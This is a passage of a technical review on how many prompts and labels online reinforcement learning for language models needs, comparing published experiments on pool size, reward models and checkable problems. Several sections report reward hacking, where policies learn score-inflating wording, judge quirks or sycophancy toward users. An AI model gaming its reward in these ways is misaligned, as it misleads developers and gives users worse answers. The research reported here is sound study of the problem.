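
- In the offline version, the starting model writes all the responses for labelling. A reward model learns from the labels, and the policy then trains against it.
- In the periodic version, the latest policy writes the responses for each new set of 25,600 labels, and both models retrain from scratch on everything so far. Using all 200,000 labels takes eight rounds.
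- In the online version, the reward model and policy update after every 64 labels.
- The full method also estimates how uncertain the reward model is and uses this to choose which responses to compare.

With fewer than 20,000 labels, the full method matched what the offline version achieved with 200,000. Earlier papers on methods for choosing comparisons had reported two- to fivefold reductions in labels, on narrower sets of prompts.

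The offline version here uses online RL against a fixed reward model, rather than DPO. The tenfold saving in labels therefore comes from gathering them during training and choosing them well, and is on top of any saving from using online RL instead of DPO. Asghari and colleagues also tried updating the policy directly from the new labels, without a reward model. That beat their offline version but fell well short of the online version with a reward model, which fits the finding that training a separate preference model makes better use of the same labels.

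A small change to the update was also important. Earlier online methods improved for a while and then collapsed. The team prevented this by adding a small positive number to every reward signal, which made the policy slightly more likely to repeat any response it had written. Some of the saving may therefore depend on careful tuning, which the researchers did by trial and error for all four versions.

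It is unknown whether the same number of human labels would achieve as much. The same simulator supplied the training labels and judged the final win rates, so a policy that learned the simulator's quirks would score well on the test. The paper's larger claim, that a million labels would match a billion gathered offline, is an extrapolation from 200,000 labels.

Other savings are in computation rather than labels. In *Data-efficient Online Training for Direct Alignment in LLMs*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues group similar prompts, sample a few from each group, and generate more pairs where the policy still tends to rank the worse response higher. This cut the computation for online DPO to about a third, with comparable accuracy. A reward model labelled all the pairs, so the experiment did not measure how much human labelling the same selection would save.

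## How many prompts does online reinforcement learning need when a model gives the reward?

Researchers who train against a reward model or a judge have achieved large gains with a few thousand well-chosen prompts. In the largest published experiment, increasing the pool from one million to six million prompts brought no improvement. The kind of prompt and the quality of the reward model often mattered more than the number of prompts. Experiments that found a benefit from extra prompts generally also trained for longer.

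### Five million extra prompts and no gain

In *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025) at ByteDance added five million prompts to a pool of one million. The new prompts came mainly from open sources and covered mathematics, coding, instruction-following and creative writing. The team then trained a model of about 25 billion parameters with PPO.

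The scoring method depended on the task. Programs were run against tests in a sandbox. For mathematics, a generative reward model compared the policy's response with a known answer. Creative writing has no known answer, so the supervised model wrote several responses and an ordinary reward model picked the best as a reference. The generative reward model then compared the policy's response with that reference. Its scores ran from 0 to 1, where 0.5 meant the response was as good as the reference.

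The model trained on six million prompts scored 37.7 on the team's first test set, the same as the model trained on the original million prompts. Its scores peaked near step 3,500 and then fell.

To find the cause, the researchers examined the rewards. About 90% of the new prompts had responses that scored above 0.5, which meant the reward model rated them better than the reference, either a correct answer or the best of several attempts. When the researchers read the responses, they found that many were worse than the reference and contained wording patterns that inflated the score. This problem was more common and more severe at higher scores.

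### How many prompts can 3,500 steps use?

Whether this experiment tested the number of prompts at all depends on the batch size, which the ByteDance paper doesn't give. The table applies the batch sizes of four other recipes to 3,500 steps: Bhaskar and colleagues, *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), which describes an NVIDIA model, *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), and Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*

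| Prompts per step | Recipe | Prompts drawn in 3,500 steps | Passes over one million | Share of six million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | Bhaskar and colleagues | 224,000 | 0.22 | 4% |
| 128 | *Nemotron 3 Nano* | 448,000 | 0.45 | 7% |
| 512 | *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* | 1,792,000 | 1.79 | 30% |
| 1,024 | Yin and colleagues | 3,584,000 | 3.58 | 60% |

With 128 prompts per step, the run would use fewer than half of the original million. Adding another five million would not increase the number of different prompts it saw, only change which ones, since five in six would now come from the new collection. With 1,024 per step, the run would go through the original pool about three and a half times, while the larger pool would last the whole run without repeats. The experiment would then show no advantage for fresh prompts over repeated ones. The dividing line is 286 prompts per step, at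 which 3,500 steps use each of a million prompts once.

The total also depends on whether a step means a round of sampling or a weight update. In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) collected responses to 1,024 prompts in each round and split them into eight weight updates of 128 prompts each. With this setup, 3,500 rounds would use about 3.6 million prompts, while 3,500 updates would use 448,000.

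### Keeping the lowest-scoring tenth

Shen and colleagues at ByteDance improved on the original million by changing which of the new prompts they used and the order of training:

1. They had the 25-billion-parameter model respond to the new prompts and scored the responses with the generative reward model.
2. They normalised the scores within each domain, because typical scores differed between, say, mathematics and creative writing.
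3. They kept the lowest-scoring 10% of the new prompts, about 500,000, and added them to the original million.
4. They began training on coding prompts alone, brought in mathematics gradually and only then moved to the full mixture.

The team calls the selection in the first three steps Pre-PPO. A low score suggests that the policy can still improve on the prompt and has not found an easy way to exploit the scorer. The fourth step puts the prompts with the most reliable rewards first.

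The team repeated the experiment on a model with about 150 billion parameters, using the same prompts they had selected with the smaller model. The second test set overlaps with the first but is harder.

| Model | Test set | Original million | With selection and new order | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25B | First | 37.7 | 38.8 | 1.1 |
| 150B | First | 49.7 | 50.8 | 1.1 |
| 25B | Second | 23.9 | 25.1 | 1.2 |
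| 150B | Second | 34.0 | 35.4 | 1.4 |

The team chose each model's best checkpoint on the first test set, so the second set gives the fairer comparison. People who rated the larger model's responses also preferred the new recipe, with an overall score of 67.6 against 64.4 (p = 0.01).

Most of the gain came from the selection. On the second test set, selection alone raised the larger model from 34.0 to 35.1, and training on code and mathematics first added another 0.3. The new order helped mainly in the areas it was meant to improve, adding 1.2 points in coding and 1.1 in science and mathematics, but it lowered the score for unfamiliar kinds of task by 0.8. With the smaller model, selection made no difference for the first 2,000 steps. After that, the model trained on the original million prompts levelled off, while the one trained on the selected prompts kept improving until step 4,000.

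Performance dropped noticeably when the team kept the lowest-scoring 20% or 50% of the new prompts instead of 10%. If training draws evenly from the pool, new prompts make up a third of the mixture at 10%, half at 20% and 71% at 50%, so the policy spends a growing share of its training on prompts whose scores are easy to inflate. The team concludes that good prompts are scarce. But the filter also removed some mathematical and logical prompts, and putting them back improved the results slightly.

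### More prompts, more responses or a larger reward model?

Hou and colleagues compared several ways to scale up online training, mostly with GLM4-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model. They collected more than 200,000 prompts and tested the policy as it trained on them. The reward rose steadily, but scores in mathematics and coding rose quickly at first and then barely changed. Because they followed single runs instead of training on pools of different sizes, their results don't separate the effect of more prompts from that of more updates. However, neither improved the mathematics and coding scores much in the later part of training.

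Generating more responses to each prompt helped up to a point. Hou and colleagues tried 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 responses, enlarging the batches to keep the number of updates the same. The largest improvement usually came from increasing the number from one to four. On AlignBench, a test of Chinese chat, performance fell significantly at 16. The table gives average scores after PPO on five tests of reasoning and knowledge. The average before PPO was 50.7.

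| Reward model | 4 responses per prompt | 16 responses per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 9B | 52.3 | 53.0 |
| 32B | 53.5 | 53.6 |

A larger reward model with four responses did better than the smaller one with sixteen. On AlignBench, however, the smaller reward model did clearly better, and the researchers suspect that the larger one had overfitted to noise in the human preferences.

The early plateau in responses is what sampling theory predicts. If a batch has $n$ prompts with $K$ responses each, the variance of the estimated update is roughly

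$$\frac{V_{\text{between}}}{n} + \frac{V_{\text{within}}}{nK}$$

where $V_{\text{between}}$ comes from differences between prompts and $V_{\text{within}}$ from differences between responses to the same prompt. Extra responses shrink only the second term. If the two variances are equal, going from one response to four cuts the total by 38%, and going from four to sixteen cuts it by a further 15%.

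*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) uses a related argument to divide a fixed computing budget. If a new prompt costs no more than another response, nearly all of the budget should go to new prompts. If the model has to process a long prompt before it can respond, more responses per prompt make sense, in proportion to

$$\left(\frac{c_{\text{prompt}}}{c_{\text{response}}}\right)^{2/3}$$

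An eightfold rise in the relative compute needed to process a prompt therefore justifies four times as many responses. By contrast, in the experiments in *IsoCompute Playbook*, results on fixed hardware depended more on the number of rollouts per problem than on the number of distinct problems in a batch. The theory is about how well the measured reward carries over to new prompts, while the algorithms in those experiments need several rollouts per prompt because they learn by comparing them.

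Training with the same 32B reward model helped larger policies less, improving reasoning scores by 4.4 points for a 9B policy but only 1.9 for a 200B one. Hou and colleagues recommend collecting as many varied prompts as possible to train the reward model, but only a moderate number of good ones to train the policy. In their separate test on mathematics, adding new questions improved the reward model more than adding the same number of solutions to existing questions.

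### Pools of one thousand to sixteen thousand prompts

Two studies varied the number of chat prompts while keeping the reward model fixed. Bhaskar and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to think before answering, using prompts from WildChat. Yin and colleagues trained Qwen3 4B, a pretrained model with no instruction tuning, on prompts from UltraFeedback. The numbers in brackets are prompt counts.

| Study and test | Before RL | Smallest pool | Middle pool | Largest pool |
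|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bhaskar and colleagues, three chat tests | 11.5 | 32.1 (2,000) | 33.8 (4,000) | 35.4 (7,560) |
| Bhaskar and colleagues, AlpacaEval 2 alone | 29.7 | 44.1 (2,000) | 48.5 (4,000) | 52.3 (7,560) |
| Yin and colleagues, AlpacaEval 2 | 4.3 | 34.8 (1,000) | 46.4 (3,000) | 61.2 (5,000) |

In the first study, 2,000 prompts gave 86% of the full pool's gain on the three tests combined and 64% of its gain on AlpacaEval. In the second, 1,000 prompts gave most of the gains in mathematics and coding but just over half of the gain on AlpacaEval, where the score was still rising steeply at 5,000.

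Neither study shows that the extra prompts caused the later gains. Yin and colleagues increased training steps in proportion to the pool, so the 5,000-prompt run had five times as much training as the 1,000-prompt run. In the other study, the full run made a single pass of about 120 steps. If the smaller runs also made one pass, the run on 2,000 prompts stopped after about 30 steps. Training on 1,000 prompts for five times as many passes would separate the effect of more prompts from the effect of more training.

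Both studies found that the choice of prompts could matter as much as their number. Yin and colleagues used the same reward model and 5,000 prompts each time, and changed only the source of the prompts. AlpacaEval scores were 34.3 with competition mathematics, 47.8 with questions from many academic subjects, 54.0 with half mathematics and half chat, and 61.2 with chat alone. Training on 5,000 mathematics prompts thus gave about the same score as training on 1,000 chat prompts. When Bhaskar and colleagues replaced the WildChat prompts with UltraFeedback's, the average over their chat tests fell from 35.4 to 32.2, about what they had got with 2,000 WildChat prompts. The average was 25.5 with a random selection of Tülu 3's supervised prompts, many of which were mathematics problems or attempts to get around safety training.

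Changing the reward model had an even larger effect. With the same prompts, a newer reward model raised that average to 39.0 and a weaker one lowered it to 14.8, while nearly quadrupling the number of prompts had added 3.3 points. Differences among good reward models can be small. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found similar PPO results across a wide range of decent reward models, and Yin and colleagues got about the same ArenaHard score with reward models of 3, 4 and 8 billion parameters, though the largest did better on AlpacaEval.

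Most studies that use rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a judge marks one at a time, have also worked with small pools. *Autorubric* (2026) used 321 training prompts, each with about seven criteria written by experts. The average score on 81 other prompts rose from 0.756 to 0.795 after 25 steps, in the third pass over the data. The training score then declined over the fourth and fifth passes. The gain may be overstated, because the researchers used the same 81 prompts to choose the checkpoint.

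*Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested random subsets of 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000 synthetic problems with rubrics. Accuracy on three mathematics competitions rose with every doubling, and on the 2025 AIME it reached 37.2% with 16,000 problems. Each run made one pass over its subset, so the model trained on the largest subset also received sixteen times as many updates as the one trained on the smallest.

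Better rubrics can raise scores without more prompts. *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) got competitive results from an 8B model with 1,000 to 3,000 training examples, and improved its rubrics over three rounds. The researchers then trained a fresh model on the final rubrics and concluded that the improvement came from the rubrics rather than the accumulated training.

### The reward model limits which prompts are usable

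A prompt is useful only if the reward model can score the responses to it, and that can rule out much of a large pool. NVIDIA's developers report in *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) that training often became unstable or collapsed when prompts were unlike those in the reward model's training data, so they drew their prompts from the reward model's own preference dataset. They also left out mathematics and competitive programming, since including mathematics had lowered the model's score on the 2025 AIME by 2%. *RewardBench 2* likewise found that performance dropped significantly when the prompts for PPO came from a different distribution than the reward model's. Ivison and colleagues' results fit the same pattern, since the unlabelled mathematics prompts that improved their model worked best with their strongest reward model.

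Apple selects prompts by how reliable their rewards are likely to be. According to *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025), Apple trained a separate reward model to estimate how well human preference labels agree with the rankings implied by its scores. Among prompts with similar meanings, Apple keeps those with the highest estimated agreement. Like ByteDance's method, which keeps prompts with low scores, this discards prompts on which the reward is likely to mislead the policy.

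### Why returns flatten

Part of the explanation is that the policy learns nothing from many prompts, because all their rollouts receive the same score. This happens often when a judge only passes or fails a response. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) compares such a reward with a finer rubric score. The paper's training code draws a new group when all the rubric scores in a group are equal. The researchers switched this off for the pass-or-fail runs, because it would have hidden the stalled learning they wanted to measure.

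The number of useful prompts in a pool depends on the scorer as well as the policy. In *Reward and Guidance through Rubrics* (2025), training progressed more steadily when a judge scored separate criteria than when the reward gave most groups only zeros. In *QUBRIC* (2026), two judges scored responses to the same prompts on the same criteria, and one produced fewer groups in which every response passed or every response failed.

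Reward models rarely give exactly equal scores, but near-ties cause a different problem. If two rollouts score 0.80 and 0.81, GRPO gives them advantages of −1 and +1 because it divides by the standard deviation. They would get the same advantages if they had scored 0.20 and 0.90. If the difference of 0.01 is just error in the reward model, the policy learns from that error as strongly as it would from a real difference. Without the division, the policy would learn very little from the pair. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that when a reward model gives a policy's responses similar scores, the expected reward rises slowly, however accurate the reward model is. A reward model that works well for one policy can work poorly for another because the two policies write different responses.

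More prompts also cannot correct the reward model's errors. They give a better estimate of how to raise its score, but Aouad and colleagues found that the achievable gain rises very slowly with the number of comparisons used to train the reward model. In the ByteDance experiment, the limit depended on the scorer. Results improved throughout training on tasks scored by running tests. They improved until about step 2,800 on tasks where the generative reward model had a known answer. They began to fall after about step 2,100 on tasks where it had only a reference chosen by another reward model.

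The reward model's errors are only part of the explanation, because training also fails to achieve all the improvement that the reward model makes possible. With the same reward model, Hou and colleagues got much larger gains by picking the best of several responses than by training with PPO. The ByteDance team found that its trained policy's responses were only about as good as the best of five from the supervised model.

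Finally, training makes the policy's responses more alike. If a policy gives its favourite kind of answer 70% of the time, all eight responses in a group will be of that kind about 6% of the time. If the share rises to 95%, this happens about two-thirds of the time. Later prompts then provide fewer contrasts to learn from, even if the policy has never seen them. The ByteDance team found that entropy, which measures how varied the responses are, declined continuously, and considers this decline a main obstacle to getting more from additional prompts.

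The loss of variety also makes scoring harder. The team wrote five responses to each prompt and measured how much the wording differed. Without a known answer, its generative reward model gave clearly different scores only when the responses looked very different. With a known answer, it could also separate responses that were nearly alike, and running tests worked better still. On creative tasks, a policy that has settled into one style therefore gets little guidance on how to improve within it. The selected prompts slowed the loss of variety on creative writing and role-play, where entropy stayed higher than with the original million prompts, though it fell further on mathematics and code.

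## How many prompts does online reinforcement learning need when answers can be checked?

A few thousand problems with checkable answers can support a good deal of online training, because in mathematics a policy can train on each one about 25 times without measurable harm. Some researchers have achieved large gains by training on a single problem, although most of the improvement came from abilities the model already had. Larger pools matter more when the model is unfamiliar with the task, and every pool becomes less useful as the policy learns to solve its problems.

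A policy can exploit the learned scores of a reward model or judge. Checkable problems avoid this if the checker is sound and the answer key is correct, though a checker that is itself a language model can still be fooled. With a small pool, the policy can still overfit by learning the particular problems, and it can also run out of problems to learn from.

### What more problems add

Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters on more than 50,000 mathematics problems. They used GRPO with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for any other, and ran each configuration three times. Their test loss $L$ is the share of 500 held-out problems that the model gets wrong. For a model with $N$ parameters that has trained on $D$ problems, they found

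$$\log L = -k(N)\log D + E(N), \qquad k(N) = \frac{K_{\max}}{1 + N_0/N}$$

This is a power law in which the exponent $k(N)$ measures how fast errors fall as data grows, and $E(N)$ sets the starting level. The exponent rises with model size toward a ceiling, $K_{\max}$, and reaches half that ceiling at $N_0$ parameters. Fitting the formula to the pretrained models with up to 32 billion parameters gave $K_{\max} = 0.163$ and $N_0 = 17$ billion, and it then closely predicted the 72B model's results. The table shows what these values imply.

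| Model size | Exponent | Fall in errors when the data doubles |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 0.005 | 0.3% |
| 7B | 0.048 | 3.2% |
| 32B | 0.106 | 7.1% |
| 72B | 0.132 | 8.7% |

A 72B model that gets 44% of the test problems wrong would get about 40% wrong with twice as much data. To halve its errors, it would need about 190 times as much data, and probably more, because the measured curves are S-shaped and flatten toward the end. The same formula fitted Llama 3 models from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, but with a ceiling of only about 0.09.

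The law combines the effect of more problems with the effect of more training, because $D$ counts the problems a run has used so far and each one also brings more updates. The team also sorted the problems from easy to hard, so difficulty rises with $D$.

The gains carried over to other mathematics tests, from school problems to competitions, but hardly at all to other subjects. Scores on programming and science questions stayed flat, and some of the larger models got worse at logic puzzles as training went on. A bigger mathematics pool is therefore a poor substitute for problems in the subject a developer cares about.

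### Using each problem many times

Tan and colleagues fixed the total number of samples and varied the reuse factor to separate the effect of new problems from that of extra training. With a total of 50,000, a run could use 50,000 problems once, 2,000 problems 25 times or 500 problems 100 times. Each run used its own random subset of problems, with the same spread of difficulty, ordered from easy to hard on every pass.

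Using each problem up to 25 times did not significantly worsen the final test loss, but the models clearly overfitted at 100 uses, so the safe limit in this setup lies between 25 and 100. Below that limit, the total amount of training mattered much more than the number of distinct problems. Qwen3's run would have been well within the limit if it used each of its 3,995 reasoning problems five or six times.

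The result at 100 uses per problem may exaggerate the harm from repetition. Each update drew 512 problems, so if the run drew about 50,000 in total, counting repeats, the smallest subset fit into a single batch. Every update would then have used nearly the same problems, with no progression from easy to hard. A run of that size also has only about 100 updates, and using each problem 25 times might have a different effect if those uses were spread over thousands of updates.

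### Training on a single problem

*Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tests the smallest possible pool. Training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model that Alibaba had already specialised in mathematics, on one problem raised its score on MATH-500 from 36.0% to 73.6%. Training on 1,209 problems, including that one, gave the same score. Averaged over six mathematics tests, the model scored 35.7% after training on the one problem and 35.9% after training on all 1,209.

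To find candidates, the team trained the model on all 1,209 problems for 500 steps and ranked them by how much its accuracy on each varied between passes. One of the best is an easy algebra question about wind pressure on a sail, whose last step is finding the cube root of 2,048. Before training, the model gave the right answer, 12.7, in 58% of its attempts, although the answer key had 12.8. The ranking wasn't essential, because most of the other problems the team tried individually raised the MATH-500 score by about 30 points. The two clear exceptions were a problem with a wrong answer key and one that was too hard, so the model almost never earned a reward on either.

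Each training batch held 128 copies of the problem, and the policy sampled eight responses to each, for a total of 1,024 rollouts. The policy solved the problem almost every time before step 100, yet its test scores kept rising for more than 1,000 steps. The team also rewarded varied output, which caused occasional mistakes. Without any mistakes, the advantages would all have been zero. A policy that is right 99.5% of the time still makes at least one mistake in about 4% of its groups of eight, or about five groups per step. When only one response in a group is wrong, it gets an advantage of −2.65, so the rare mistakes have a strong effect.

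Overfitting appeared only after about 1,400 steps, or some 180,000 uses of the problem. The policy's reasoning on that problem began to fill with unreadable text in several languages, but its answers to test problems remained normal and accurate.

The results on other models were less dramatic. The table gives average scores over the six tests. All runs with one problem use the sail question, and the sets of four and 16 problems come from the ranking.

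| Starting model | Before RL | 1 problem | 4 problems | 16 problems | 1,209 problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 17.6 | 35.0 | 36.0 | Not given | 35.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 22.4 | 40.2 | 42.5 | 42.5 | 42.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 17.5 | 19.0 | 19.8 | Not given | 19.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2.0 | 15.0 | 16.5 | 21.0 | 22.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 37.4 | 44.3 | 46.8 | 47.9 | 49.1 |

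For the last two models, a single problem gave only about 60 to 65% of the full set's gain, while 16 problems gave at least 90%. One, Qwen2.5-1.5B, has no special training in mathematics. The other, which had already learned long reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, began to get worse after about 100 steps on one problem but kept improving for longer on four or 16.

*One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) found that training on one well-chosen mathematics problem also improved results in physics, chemistry and biology. A synthetic problem that combined several subjects worked better than any natural one.

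### How much did the model already know?

Much of the gain from training on one problem came from learning to present an answer. Wang and colleagues tested this by rewarding any response in which the checker could find a final answer, correct or not. Training on only the sail question with this reward raised the MATH-500 score from 36.0% to 65.4%, compared with 72.8% when the answer had to be correct. Formatting alone explains about four-fifths of the gain on MATH-500 and two-thirds of the average gain over the six tests. Training on all 1,209 problems with the formatting reward gave almost the same result as using it on the sail question alone.

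The 7B model got most of the benefit without any training. When the researchers put the sail question and a solution written by the model into the prompt, its MATH-500 score rose from 51.0% to 75.4%, compared with 79.2% after reinforcement learning on that question.

The model's training data may also have included the test problems. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. The model reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and answered 53.6% of the incomplete problems correctly. The corresponding figures for Llama 3.1 8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a newer test, the Qwen model completed none of the problems. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) found the same pattern of memorisation in Qwen3 8B, but not in Llama or OLMo models.

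Memorisation would help explain why Qwen models can improve even when the reward is random. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews this debate. In the best-known experiment, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 21.4 points and correct rewards raised it by 29.1, so most of the gain did not require knowing which answers were right. When Wu, Zhang and colleagues trained and tested the model on newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards gave steady gains.

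Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mirage or Method?* that a model's existing ability matters more than leaked test questions. They measured ability by pass@$k$, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. On a set of puzzles about unfamiliar operations, Qwen2.5-7B showed no sign of memorisation but often found a correct answer within several attempts. Training with random rewards still raised its score from 27.2% to 53.6%, so leaked questions can't fully explain why random rewards help. Correct rewards raised the score to 82.4%.

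In the same study, training on a single problem generally improved the task it came from, but wider gains appeared mainly where the model was already strong. Ordinary training on a full dataset also worked on unfamiliar tasks, raising Qwen2.5-7B's score on a set of logic puzzles from 1.5% to 42.6%.

A model can even improve without training on any actual problems. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) replaced the problems with random tokens, kept the instruction to solve a math problem, and assigned rewards by coin toss. A version of OLMo 2 rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5% on held-out problems. A large gain from a tiny pool is therefore weak evidence that the pool taught the model any mathematics.

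This concern also applies to larger pools. *Same Answer, New Box* (2026) cites an experiment in which Wang and Heckel adapted every model, including the starting models, to a test's format before comparing them. Most of the difference between the reinforcement-learned models and their starting models disappeared. Pools of very different sizes can produce equal scores if they mainly teach the answer format.

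### Selecting 1,389 problems

In Li, Zou and Liu (2025), in *LIMR*, the pool is small but not extreme. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with PPO on 8,523 competition problems and recorded the reward on each one during every pass. They then kept the problems whose rewards rose in step with the average. If $r_i^k$ is the reward on problem $i$ in pass $k$ and $\bar r^k$ is the average over all problems, the score is

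$$s_i = 1 - \frac{\sum_k (r_i^k - \bar r^k)^2}{\sum_k (1 - \bar r^k)^2}$$

A problem that follows the average exactly scores 1. One that the policy solves every time from the start scores 0, and one that it never solves usually scores below 0. Keeping only the problems that scored above 0.6 left 1,389. The table compares the results of training on different pools.

| Training problems | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | AMC 2023 | Average |
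|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.7 | 52.4 | 52.5 | 40.5 |
| All 8,523 | 32.5 | 76.6 | 61.9 | 57.0 |
| 1,389 selected | 32.5 | 78.0 | 63.8 | 58.1 |
| 1,389 random | 25.8 | 66.0 | 56.3 | 49.4 |

The selected problems did as well as the full pool. Their lead of 1.1 points is well within the noise, since it comes from seven questions on MATH-500 and less than one on AMC. A developer still has to collect all 8,523 problems, because selecting among them requires several passes of training on the full pool.

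The random subset is more relevant to pool size. It scored 7.6 points below the full pool overall and 10.6 points below it on MATH-500, a gap clearly larger than the error with 500 questions. This suggests that more problems help when nobody has selected them, but a shortage of problems can't easily explain the subset's low MATH-500 score. Wang and colleagues trained the same model on only 16 random problems and got 76.0% on that test, ten points more than Li and colleagues got from 1,389. The two teams used different algorithms and settings, which may have mattered more than the number of problems.

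### Do long runs need larger pools?

A longer run uses each problem more often, so a pool that is large enough for 100 steps may be too small for 2,000. This fits the 1,209-problem run by Wang and colleagues, in which test scores stopped improving noticeably after about 1,000 steps. By then the policy had used each problem about 106 times, close to the number of uses at which Tan and colleagues saw overfitting. A run on 7,500 problems reached its best average, 36.7%, at the last step, after using each problem about 34 times. But a run on a single problem also peaked at the last step, so the timing alone is weak evidence.

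Olmo 3's 2,300-step run shows that a fixed pool of about 105,000 prompts can support long training, but its developers did not repeat the run with a smaller pool. A direct test would compare training on a fixed pool with training on one that receives new problems, over thousands of steps and with everything else the same.

Overfitting can also occur when a program generates the problems. In *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents*, Normann, Happe and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to gain administrator access on Linux test machines, with an automatic check for success. The training and held-out scenarios came from the same ten templates but differed in their details. Across four versions of the reward, all based on verified success, held-out success peaked at 87 to 90% between steps 200 and 400, then fell to 75 to 87% by step 1,000. Success on the training scenarios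 stayed high.

The largest fall, from 90% to 75%, came with a bonus for succeeding in fewer rounds. The researchers suggest that this bonus encouraged the agent to try familiar tricks before looking for evidence that they would work. The other three falls, of 3 to 8 points, are within the error for 100 test runs, and some decline was likely because the comparison was with the best of ten checkpoints. Still, all four versions declined. A generator can produce many scenarios from ten templates, but their variety is limited, so the number of distinct prompts may greatly overstate the pool's effective size.

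### How a pool runs out

A pool can become useless without any overfitting, because a problem that the policy always solves adds nothing to a GRPO update. Sha, Zhai and Zhao (2026), in *ThinkPrior*, give the chance that a group of $G$ rollouts contains both correct and incorrect answers when the policy solves the problem with probability $p$:

$$U(p) = 1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$$

With eight rollouts, the chance of getting both correct and incorrect answers is 99% for a problem the policy solves half the time, but only 34% for one it solves 5% or 95% of the time.

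A hypothetical pool of 10,000 problems, considered at three points in training, includes 1,000 that the policy never solves, perhaps because they are too hard or have wrong answer keys.

| Chance of solving the problem | Chance of a useful group | Problems at the start | Problems midway | Problems late in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 5% | 34% | 2,000 | 1,000 | 500 |
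| 50% | 99% | 5,000 | 2,500 | 500 |
| 95% | 34% | 1,500 | 3,000 | 2,000 |
| 100% | 0% | 500 | 2,500 | 6,000 |
| Useful groups in one pass | | 6,140 | 3,830 | 1,340 |

The policy's average success rate rises from 45% to 82%, while the useful share of the pool falls from 61% to 13%. A batch of 128 problems contains about 79 useful groups at the start and 17 late in training. If the algorithm keeps sampling until it has 128 useful groups, it needs about 1,670 rollouts per update at the start and 7,660 at the end. The starting share is realistic. When Sha and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on randomly chosen problems, 38% of the groups in the first ten steps were useless.

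Adding another 10,000 problems from the same source might not help much. If the policy has learned the general skill, it will also solve most of the new problems every time, and the useful share will stay near 13%. If it has only learned the answers to the old problems, the new ones will be harder and therefore more useful. A developer can check which is the case by comparing the policy's success rate on the training pool with its rate on unused problems from the same source.

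Larger groups of rollouts make more of the remaining problems useful. With 32 rollouts per problem instead of eight, the late pool would yield about 2,520 useful groups per pass, which is nearly twice as many but takes four times the computation. In tests with 7B models, Tan and colleagues found that groups of 32 gave the lowest error for a given number of problems, although smaller groups were better when computing power was limited.

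Useless problems can also be avoided before sampling. Sha and colleagues first have a smaller model attempt every problem, then use its success rates to predict which ones will give the policy mixed results. In a comparison with 16 runs per method, this cut the share of useless groups early in training by 55%, but MATH-500 accuracy rose by only 0.7 points, with a 95% interval from −2.2 to 3.5. In *Small Generalizable Prompt Predictive Models Can Steer Efficient RL Post-Training*, Qu, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead predict each problem's difficulty from the policy's record on the whole pool. Their method trained up to twice as fast as random sampling and used up to 69% fewer rollouts than testing extra problems and discarding the useless ones.

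These methods find useful problems faster but don't create any, so a policy that has mastered its pool eventually needs harder ones. The new problems must not be too hard. When Wu, Wang and colleagues began training on logic puzzles, the model failed every attempt at every puzzle in some batches, and the researchers often had to fill a batch with copies of the few usable puzzles. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) describes a threshold in small controlled models. Below it, training only strengthened behaviours the model already had, while above it, the model discovered a new behaviour and applied it to other kinds of problem. Near the threshold, the outcome depended on chance, so a single run could make the same pool look either sufficient or useless.

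## Does a larger pool stop a model from learning its judge's quirks?

A larger prompt pool makes it harder for a policy to raise its score by memorising responses to particular prompts. It helps much less against judge quirks, which are features such as length or a stock phrase that the judge overrates on almost any prompt. The policy may even learn these quirks more reliably from a larger pool. In an experiment with preference pairs, a model's habit of giving in to users strengthened steadily as the dataset grew from 10,000 pairs to 125,000. The evidence for online training is less direct because the main experiments with flawed scorers did not test the effect of pool size.

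### Memorised responses and shared quirks

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write a judge's score as the true quality of a response plus a bias plus noise. To see what a larger pool can do, it helps to separate errors that belong to a single prompt from errors that recur on every prompt:

$$s(x,y) = q(x,y) + b\,f(y) + e(x,y)$$

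Here $q$ is the true quality of response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $f(y)$ is 1 if the response has a certain feature and 0 if it doesn't. The quirk is $b$, the bonus the judge gives that feature on every prompt. The last term, $e$, is an error specific to one prompt, such as a wrong answer key.

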